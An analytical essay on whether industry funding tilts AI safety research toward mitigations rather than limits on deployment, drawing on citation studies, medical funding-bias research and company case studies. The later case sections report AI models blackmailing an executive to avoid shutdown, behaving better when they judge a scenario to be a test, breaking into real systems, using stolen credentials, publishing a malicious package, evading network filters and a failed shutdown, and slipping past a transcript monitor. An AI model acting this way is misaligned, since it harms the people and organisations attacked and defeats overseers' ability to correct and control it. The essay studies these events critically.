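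People who speak to reporters are not a random sample of a company's researchers. Someone who left in anger is more likely to talk than a colleague who published without trouble, but non-disclosure agreements and the fear of losing a job keep some people with serious complaints quiet. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

Companies sometimes answer allegations of suppression by pointing to damaging results they have published, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their tests for biological weapons. Such results show that a company doesn't hide all its bad news, but it could still be withholding much of it. The makers of the 12 antidepressants accurately reported three of their 36 unsuccessful trials, and a reader who knew only about those three could easily have thought the companies candid.

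## Whose research is cited

If researchers mostly cite papers on mitigations, policymakers and newcomers to the field will come across those first, even if many published findings imply that deployment should be limited. No known study compares how many citations the two kinds of AI paper receive. The available AI studies mostly compare papers by who funded or wrote them, while some medical studies also record whether the result suited the funder.

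### Papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues, compares 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, focusing mainly on 2018 to 2022. The researchers took funders' names mostly from the papers' acknowledgements and counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit. Companies funded about a tenth of the papers.

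| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages are less useful because each group had its own threshold, set by its h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. The threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers, and 570 is 12 per cent of the 4,801 papers in that group. For papers with public or nonprofit funding, it was 893. A group's h-index also tends to grow more slowly than its number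 of papers, so small groups tend to get higher percentages.

Even a paper by Google staff could count as unfunded if it acknowledged no funder. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that only 15.3 per cent of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, named both the funding agency and its country.

To allow for the different sizes of the groups, Gnewuch and colleagues devised the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR). For a funding type f, it is:

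CPR(f) = C(f) ÷ (C × N(f) ÷ N)

C(f) is the number of citations from AI papers to papers with that type of funding, and C is the number to all papers. N(f) and N are the corresponding numbers of papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have company funding and the 1,000 papers receive 20,000 citations in total. The company-funded papers would receive 2,000 citations if funding made no difference. If they receive 2,600, their ratio is 1.3. The other 900 papers then receive 17,400 citations instead of the expected 18,000, so their ratio is about 0.97. One group's ratio can therefore rise only if another's falls.

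The ratio for company-funded papers rose after 2019 and was above 1 by 2021, while the ratio for unfunded papers fell. Unfunded papers still had the higher ratio until 2022, which is surprising given how few citations they have in the table. This may be because the ratio covers papers that AI researchers cite, including papers from outside the ten conferences, while the table covers citations to the conference papers. Famous papers by company staff that acknowledged no funding may also have raised the unfunded group's ratio.

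### Do company-funded papers mainly cite one another?

Gnewuch and colleagues describe company-funded research as increasingly insular. They found that the share of citations going to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher in company-funded research than the average across all three funding groups. Because that average includes the company-funded group itself, the gap with the average of the other two groups is 3 points. Both of those groups favoured papers with their own type of funding more strongly than the company-funded group did.

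In 2022, about 15 per cent of the references in an average company-funded paper were to other company-funded papers. This share had grown by 41 per cent since 2018. But the share of references to company-funded work also grew in other papers, by 44 per cent in those with public or nonprofit funding and by 39 per cent in those with no funding. Because the whole field was citing company-funded research more, the trend is better evidence of that research's growing influence than of company researchers becoming more insular.

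### A few very influential papers

Strauss and colleagues studied five companies and six universities and found that they differed slightly in the topics they covered but much more in how often their papers were cited. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, with credit for joint papers again split. The companies varied widely, from 278 citations per paper at OpenAI to 32 at Microsoft, which was barely ahead of the University of Washington's 30. The data did not include a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

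The researchers then used a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being in the most-cited 1 per cent, adjusting for whether it concerned safety and, if so, which of eight safety topics it covered. The chance was at most 1 or 2 per cent for university papers and up to about 9 per cent for company papers, which they describe as 4.5 times the odds. The estimate is rough because the top 1 per cent contains only about 94 papers. They also did not adjust for authors' reputations or team sizes.

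Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found a similar gap in a larger sample of AI papers published from 2012 onwards. Papers written only by company researchers averaged 83.6 citations, compared with about 17 for papers written only at universities. The company average fell to 41.3 without Google's papers and to 24.3 without those of the three largest corporate publishers.

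Company papers at five major AI conferences averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was 5 for both, so a small number of very highly cited company papers produced the gap. The topics of a few such papers could affect the balance between mitigations and restrictions more than the topics of hundreds of others. Among the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues examined, the companies' lead in citations came mainly from alignment, which mostly produces mitigations, and from testing and evaluation, which can support either response.

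### Social media research in leading journals

The closest case that has been measured is outside AI safety. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examines 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It identifies authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie counts as disclosable if it fell within the period that the journal asks authors to declare, which ranges from three to five years.

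Researchers found disclosable ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent of the papers contained enough information for a reader to identify a tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents.

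Of the 1,210 authors, 21 per cent had ties to companies. The 10 per cent with the most company support accounted for 79 per cent of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if companies seek out scientists who are already prominent.

Some journal editors had industry ties too. The researchers identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34 per cent of these editors had a tie. About a third of those papers had an editor whose tie was recent enough to require disclosure, but none of the papers mentioned it. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11 per cent were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

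Journals rarely name their reviewers, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30 per cent of them had recent ties. If that rate holds for anonymous reviewers, the chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie is about 50 per cent. On this basis, the researchers estimate that 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer.

That estimate measures contact with companies more than influence by them. The most common tie was a past collaboration, and a project with a Microsoft researcher counts even if the later paper is about X. Reviewers who agree to be named may also differ from those who don't. But the researchers probably missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which editors had received company funding. The researchers have not released the data, because it would identify individuals,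 so outsiders cannot check how they classified each tie.

### The shortage of papers on platform dynamics

The researchers looked for agenda bias by grouping papers that cited the same earlier work, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two papers that share many references probably address similar questions, even if they use different words. A computer program found five clusters of 31 to 82 papers, which the researchers labelled misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour.

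Three of the clusters had about as many industry ties as expected if topic made no difference. Ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, which included many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, the cluster most likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with industrial distraction, because studies of why users share falsehoods usually lead to mitigations, while studies of how a platform spreads them are more likely to give a reason to limit a feature.

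Papers on platform dynamics received about twice as many citations each as papers on misinformation sharing, so other researchers do not appear to have been ignoring the less welcome topic. There were only a little over half as many papers on platform dynamics, so the two clusters had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers together received considerably more public attention, partly because there were more of them.

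The shortage was therefore in the number of papers, not in citations per paper. Researchers may have written fewer papers on platform dynamics, or these journals may have accepted fewer. The count is consistent with both explanations, and the editors' ties make the second hard to dismiss. The shortage could also have an innocent cause, since an experiment with headlines needs only an online survey, while research on a platform's algorithm may need data that the company controls. Scarcity could even raise citations per paper, because anyone writing about platforms has fewer papers to cite.

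Like the topic counts for AI safety, these clusters do not show what the papers found.

### Other reasons company papers attract citations

Company researchers can often do studies that nobody else can. For example, only a social media company can run an experiment across its whole platform, and other researchers will cite the results because there is no substitute. None of these studies separates this advantage from the effect of funding.

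Computing power seems to explain little of the difference in how often papers are cited. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the fifth with the most computing capacity had 84 to 90 per cent of the total capacity each year, but 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Ten times the capacity was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding capacity to the statistical model explained less than an additional half a per cent of the variation in ranking.

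That result is limited because fewer than two in five of the papers gave both the type and number of processors. Chen and colleagues also measured the hardware that researchers reported, not how long they used it, so two teams with the same eight processors might have run them for an hour or for three months.

Usefulness may affect citations more than funding does. Meta's researchers created PyTorch, a free software library for machine learning, and people who use it often cite the paper that introduced it. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that patents drew on only 6.9 per cent of 533 papers about privacy, but that those few papers received 44.5 per cent of the citations to the whole group. For fairness, patents drew on 4.9 per cent of papers, which received 25.5 per cent of the citations. Inventors may have read these papers because they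 were already famous. But if people cite what they can use, a paper that introduces a new filter will be cited by those who adopt the filter or try to improve it, while engineers can't build on a good argument for delaying a release. Mitigation papers could therefore receive more citations than papers about limiting deployment even if no company funded any research.

Fame and publicity are harder to separate from funding, because companies can hire well-known scientists and promote their work. Färber and Tampakis found that the average online attention score was 28.6 for company papers and 12.0 for university papers, but the median was 3 for both. As with citations, a few papers got most of the attention.

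### Does a convenient result attract more citations?

Medical researchers have compared how often articles are cited according to who funded them and what they found. *Characteristics Associated with Citation Rate of the Medical Literature* (Kulkarni, Busse and Shams, 2007) followed 328 articles from three leading medical journals for about five years. It counted a result as favourable to industry if a company's drug or device improved health or did not cause an expected harm. The table shows how many more citations a year each group of articles received than articles with neither company funding nor a favourable result. The figures allow for the journal, medical field, sample size and whether a named group was listed as an author.

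| Company funding | Favourable result | Articles | Extra citations a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 212 | Baseline | |
| Yes | No | 40 | 3.9 | −6.1 to 14.0 |
| No | Yes | 34 | 2.5 | −8.2 to 13.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 42 | 25.7 | 8.5 to 42.9 |

Articles with both company funding and a favourable result received about 26 more citations a year, but neither factor made a clear difference alone. The average article received 24. News coverage had no significant association with citations once Kulkarni and colleagues allowed for the other factors, so it did not explain the gap. Companies may have promoted the favourable results, or those articles may have described new treatments that doctors went on to use. The group without favourable results also includes articles that did not test a company's product at all, so the comparison is not simply between favourable and unfavourable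 results.

Research on cancer trials gives some support to the idea that useful treatments attract citations. According to *Impact factor and citation metrics in phase III cancer trials*, industry-sponsored trials had a median citation score of 8.8, compared with 3.3 for trials without industry funding. After adjustment for other factors, trials that led to a drug's approval had higher scores, but trials with positive results did not. But approval usually depends on a positive trial, so adjusting for approval could hide much of the effect of a positive result.

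In other areas of medicine, researchers have clearly cited positive results more often. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* compares eight major trials of tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Trials that found a significant benefit received more than three times as many citations as neutral trials and nearly ten times as many as negative ones. With only eight trials, one famous study can have a large effect on these ratios, but trials of similar drugs showed the same pattern.

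*Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding* (Golder and McCambridge, 2021) examined 60 reviews of alcohol and heart disease. All 14 reviews by authors who had ever received alcohol industry funding concluded that drinking could protect the heart, compared with 25 of the other 46. The 14 also received more citations. But they tended to cover heart disease in general, while many of the others covered a single condition such as stroke. A broader review is useful to more authors.

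In AI research, there is less sign of a citation penalty for unwelcome subjects. In Strauss and colleagues' data, papers on high-risk subjects received 4.4 per cent of the citations to company papers and 6.4 per cent of the citations to university papers, close to their share of each group's papers. Researchers cited them about as often as other papers from the same kind of institution. However, many of the high-risk papers were not about safety, and some may have been reassuring.

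Critical AI papers seem to get more citations than average. Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022), in *Did AI get more negative recently?*, trained a language model to score more than 41,000 papers by their stance towards earlier research, from −1 for papers that found it badly flawed to +1 for papers that built on it. One critical paper, for example, showed that a model's near-human score on a reasoning test came entirely from misleading statistical cues in the questions. Fewer than 4 per cent of papers had a negative score, but those at −0.3 or below received more citations than the average paper from the same year.

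Fame does not seem to explain this, because the researchers who wrote the most negative papers had less impressive citation records than others. However, that comparison included only 69 very negative papers, and Beese and colleagues did not record who funded them. Their score also measures criticism of research, not reasons to limit a product. A paper showing that a company's safety filter fails would probably score as negative whether it recommended a better filter or a delay.

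## Cases in which company research supported restriction

Several companies have limited their own products because of research they paid for, including a drug company that stopped selling one of its best-selling medicines, so industry funding does not always suppress inconvenient results. But the limits range from a permanent withdrawal to a pause of a few days, and some followed an accident rather than a study.

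### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) worldwide because of a trial it had sponsored. Sismondo accuses Merck of designing the drug's trials to look good. Vioxx had earned the company about $2.5 billion in 2003.

Merck tested whether Vioxx could stop growths in the bowel from coming back, hoping to open a new market for the drug. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 patients to Vioxx or a placebo, and Bresalier and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, a ratio of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), or about one extra case for every 140 patients who took the drug for a year. An outside safety board recommended stopping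 the trial early, and Merck withdrew the drug soon afterwards.

Merck withdrew Vioxx instead of choosing a mitigation. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new warning on the label, but that patients had other treatments. In February 2005, advisers to the FDA voted 17 to 15 that the drug could be sold again, but Merck did not bring it back.

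The withdrawal also came late. In 2000 another Merck trial, VIGOR, had compared Vioxx with the painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published article left out three of the 20. The researchers later said these three had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck argued that the two groups differed because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx damaged it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not rule this out. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

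Jüni and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2004) pooled the trials available by the end of 2000 and found that patients on the painkiller Vioxx had 2.3 times the control groups' risk of a heart attack (95% CI 1.22 to 4.33). Merck added information about heart risks to the label in 2002 and kept selling the drug for more than two years.

Merck's own research produced both the early evidence that it explained away and the later evidence that led it to withdraw Vioxx. The later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck could no longer attribute the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. An outside board also monitored patients' safety. Merck had to consider lawsuits too. It eventually paid $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, and would probably have faced more claims if it had kept selling the drug after such a clear result.

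### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI imposed one of the first well-known restrictions on a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

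At the start, OpenAI had samples of the model's writing and a list of possible misuses, but no study showing how much harm anyone could do with it. The delay gave it time to look for evidence of danger. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that, so releasing the full model added little to what people could already do.

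When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its program for detecting GPT-2's writing was right about 95 per cent of the time, which the company did not think was good enough to rely on alone. OpenAI thus lifted the restriction without a fully effective mitigation. The restriction had also become less effective by then, because two recent Brown University graduates had released their own copy of the model in August.

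Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the decision did attract some. The case is also a weak test of industry funding, because in February 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no language model on sale. It announced its profit-making arm the following month. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and sold access, which let it cut off people who misused the model but also gave it a source of revenue.

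### *Gender Shades* and facial recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at MIT. Timnit Gebru, who later had the dispute with Google over language models, worked at Microsoft, which sold one of the programs. They tested the programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives the error rates for the two groups whose rates differed most.

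| Program | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A Microsoft employee co-wrote the study, which embarrassed the company. But the project grew out of Buolamwini's work at MIT, so it was only partly company research.

The companies first responded with mitigations. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had improved its program by training it on more varied faces. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent for Microsoft and 17 per cent for IBM.

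In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition for a Californian police force's cars and body cameras. According to Reuters, Microsoft had concluded that officers would stop too many innocent women and members of minorities, because the company had trained its software mostly on pictures of white men. The errors reported in *Gender Shades* had the same cause, so this is the clearest link between such research and a restriction.

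Companies adopted the best-known limits in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon, whose program Raji and Buolamwini had also tested, banned police use of it for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it. The error rates had been public for more than two years, so the protests better explain the timing, but the research gave the companies a documented reason to single out this product.

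In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that guessed people's gender, age and emotions, and that it would make customers apply to use facial recognition. It had already fixed most of the gender errors that Buolamwini and Gebru measured, but its stated concerns included stereotyping and discrimination, which a more accurate program could still cause.

### Anthropic's advice about autonomous agents

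Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies, where they could read and send emails without human approval. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

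Anthropic wrote that the results suggested "caution about deploying current models in roles with minimal human oversight" and access to sensitive information. This advice to restrict where people used the models, including Anthropic's own, was not binding, and Anthropic kept Opus 4 on sale. The advice had no end date, although "current" implied that better models might make it unnecessary. Anthropic also recommended mitigations, such as having a person approve actions that would be hard to reverse.

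The experiment gave only limited grounds for a stronger restriction. The researchers deliberately left the models few ways to reach their goals without doing harm, and Anthropic knew of no similar behaviour in real use. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This could mean that ordinary safety tests make such models look better behaved than they are.

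Anthropic published a result in which its own leading model was among the worst, although publication may have helped its reputation for candour and the inclusion of rivals' models made the problem look industry-wide.

### Mythos for some customers and Fable for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had found in its own tests to be exceptionally good at identifying and exploiting flaws in software. Because of these results, it placed a binding limit on deployment, offering the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

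By November 2026 Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company combined a mitigation, Fable's safeguards, with a restriction on who can use the less guarded Mythos.

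The restriction has stayed in place alongside the mitigation, unlike a limit that a company lifts for everyone when a safeguard is ready. It costs Anthropic much less than withholding the model would, because most customers can do their work with Fable. Selective access can also help a company's business by building close relationships with banks, software makers and other large organisations. But a vetted hospital laboratory and an anonymous buyer pose different risks, so treating them differently is sensible even if it is profitable.

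### Anthropic's assessment of its models' break-ins

Anthropic has also published research on serious failures by models it was already selling. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to Anthropic, all three incidents involved a test environment belonging to an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

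Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The timing suggests that an outside investigation can improve a company's account of its incidents before the investigators reach conclusions.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and judged the behaviour misaligned, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic could have kept the milder explanation if it had wanted only to protect its products.

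In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials to get a phone number, then found a free email service and registered an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic tested whether the model had simply been mistaken. It reran the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model given the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

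In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic called that rate concerning but was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour.

These findings gave a reason to limit where such models can act without supervision, but Anthropic mostly responded with mitigations. It added tests and monitoring, and trained its models further. It also began requiring outside partners to meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which is a narrow restriction on testing. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) reports that the company also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams.

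Some of the evidence supported relying on mitigations. The models had been running without their usual protections, and Anthropic calculated that Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. The company's new live monitors also caught such behaviour reliably. But a separate monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the incident as one where nothing real was at stake.

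Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took unauthorised actions there too, so a faulty set-up does not explain all of its unauthorised actions.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. In the full assessment, published in September, the company weakened that argument by acknowledging that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The assessment also supported a coordinated slowdown across the industry, which would be a much larger restriction than anything Anthropic adopted alone but would depend on other companies agreeing.

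### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times between July and October 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and was testing internally. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests.

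After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI says it also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems.

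In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity. A research finding therefore contributed to the pause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have been enough without the break-in.

The pause disrupted OpenAI's work. The company said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It estimated that monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checked. Fortune (2026) reports that the new procedures required staff to pause the training run if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

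The safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web used a gap in the network's filters to reach a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it.

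OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The company said in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defences.

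Work resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards, and OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its leading models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start again with more alignment training. Three weeks after work resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported finding new vulnerabilities in one of OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings cast some doubt on whether the safeguards were good enough when the pause ended.

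A pause in training restricts deployment only if it delays a release. The August pause may have delayed one, because it covered models that OpenAI meant to sell. The September pause applied only to internal work, and Beijing Business Today reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers ran as normal.

### Short limits and mixed motives

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out Anthropic's incident assessment, which led mostly to mitigations.

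| Case | What prompted the limit | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | A company trial | Permanent | Merck never resumed sales |
| GPT-2 | Fear of misuse, with little testing | Almost nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Facial recognition for police | Research on errors, then public protests | Amazon's one-year ban became indefinite | No general end to Amazon's ban |
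| Agentic misalignment | A company experiment | No set period | Advice only, so nothing to lift |
| Claude Mythos | Company tests of cyber skills | Still in force in November 2026 | Public access to Fable, but not to Mythos |
| OpenAI's August pause | A break-in and a test result | Two weeks for some training | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's September pause | An escape from a restricted network | Until 1 October | A repaired filter and further safeguards |

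Both OpenAI pauses ended when the company judged its mitigations adequate, so the length of a pause depends on how strictly the company tests its repairs. The pauses were still real restrictions. If the danger comes from a gap in a network filter, closing the gap is a better response than permanently giving up the model. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping again when its August safeguards failed, although an outside body with the power to keep the pause in place would be a stronger protection.

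Accidents prompted several of the 2026 limits, and both companies admitted that their tests had not predicted the behaviour. Company research was needed to establish what had happened, but it came after real organisations had suffered a break-in, so these cases are weaker evidence that companies will act on a worrying result before anyone is harmed.

Caution can also benefit a company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July disclosure was partly marketing, and one of its analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into more companies than OpenAI. An account of a dangerous model advertises the model's abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that in August Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. They therefore had reason to reassure investors.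 Leading companies may also face less competition if they agree to slow down together. TechSpot reports that their chief executives' support for slower development has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

These motives suggest that a company's interests do not always favour deployment. A firm may support a restriction that protects its reputation, limits its legal liability or burdens its rivals more than itself. Industry funding could therefore tilt research towards restrictions that do companies little harm, as well as towards mitigations.

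These cases show that company research can lead to restriction, but not how often it does, because they are well-known examples rather than a sample of all the worrying results that companies have found. The restrictions also differed greatly in cost. Merck gave up a drug that earned $2.5 billion a year, while no AI company is known to have permanently withdrawn a leading model because of its own safety research.

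## Other explanations, and how the claim could be tested

AI safety research could favour mitigations for reasons unrelated to industry funding. The table lists six such reasons, each with a prediction that researchers could check.

| Possible reason | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Engineers study what they can build | University engineers with no company money lean the same way |
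| Only companies can test some mitigations | The lean is weak on questions that outsiders can study equally well |
| Machine learning conferences rarely take policy papers | Company and independent papers at the same conference have a similar mix |
| Charitable funders share the companies' technical interests | Papers with charitable funding lean the same way |
| People who favour restriction avoid company jobs | Researchers' work differs before they join a company and doesn't change afterwards |
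| The evidence favours mitigation | Recommended safeguards keep working after release |

If funding contributes to the lean toward mitigations, a researcher's findings should change when their funder changes, and the lean should be strongest where a limit on deployment would cost the funder most.

University researchers have their own reasons to prefer technical work. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics, 71 per cent of them in universities, and interviews with 17. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. A doctoral student described an adviser who "just wants to improve on the benchmarks". These pressures would reduce research on harm to real users, and with it some of the evidence for limiting deployment.

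But a university group without a company grant may still share the industry's priorities. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, analysed 95,415 papers from 30 leading biomedical journals. They found large drug companies among the institutions at the centre of the co-authorship network, and more attention to drug treatment than to the social and environmental causes of disease. These findings don't show who influenced whom. If companies have shaped university research on AI, though, comparing company and university papers would understate their influence.

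Companies' access to their own models and user data explains some mitigation research, since only a company can test a new filter on millions of its customers' conversations. But companies also see their unreleased models first, which gives them the best chance of discovering a danger. Access should therefore help them find dangers as well as develop mitigations, so it can't easily explain a shortage of findings about dangers.

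Charitable funders share some technical interests with AI companies. This would be evidence against the funding explanation only if the charities' money were independent of those companies, and it is unclear whether that is true of the largest charities.

To test whether the field prefers mitigations because the evidence supports them, researchers could take 100 safeguards that papers recommended in 2024 and count the ones that outsiders had defeated two years later. If most survived, the preference would look justified. If safeguards from company papers failed much more often than the others, funding would become a more likely explanation.

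### Research on restriction outside the companies

Some groups without company funding work on restrictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that relies on donations, argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis describe the capabilities governments would need, such as locating AI chips and monitoring their use. MIRI has also drafted an international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train AI.

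MIRI publishes much of this work on its own website and as preprints, so a count of papers in the main proceedings of machine learning conferences would miss it. This supports the explanation about conferences. However, these two works are mostly about how to impose a restriction, with the need for one taken as given, and they contain few findings that imply such a need. They don't show whether MIRI's researchers would find more dangers than a company's if both ran the same tests.

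Researchers who are independent of industry do not always support a pause. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), many AI ethics researchers objected to the public letters of 2023 that called for one. Some critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others said the letters ignored harms that AI was already causing. A researcher who rejected a general pause might still support a ban on police use of facial recognition, so a fair comparison has to cover several kinds of restriction.

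### What researchers say about slowing AI

No known survey reliably compares company and university researchers' views on slowing AI down. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) came close in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. They asked whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible, but reported the answers by whether respondents thought human-level AI was inevitable, not by employer.

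Survey answers to other questions differed only slightly between sectors. For example, 47 per cent of academic researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Fewer than one in 20 of the people invited gave usable answers, so those who replied may not be typical.

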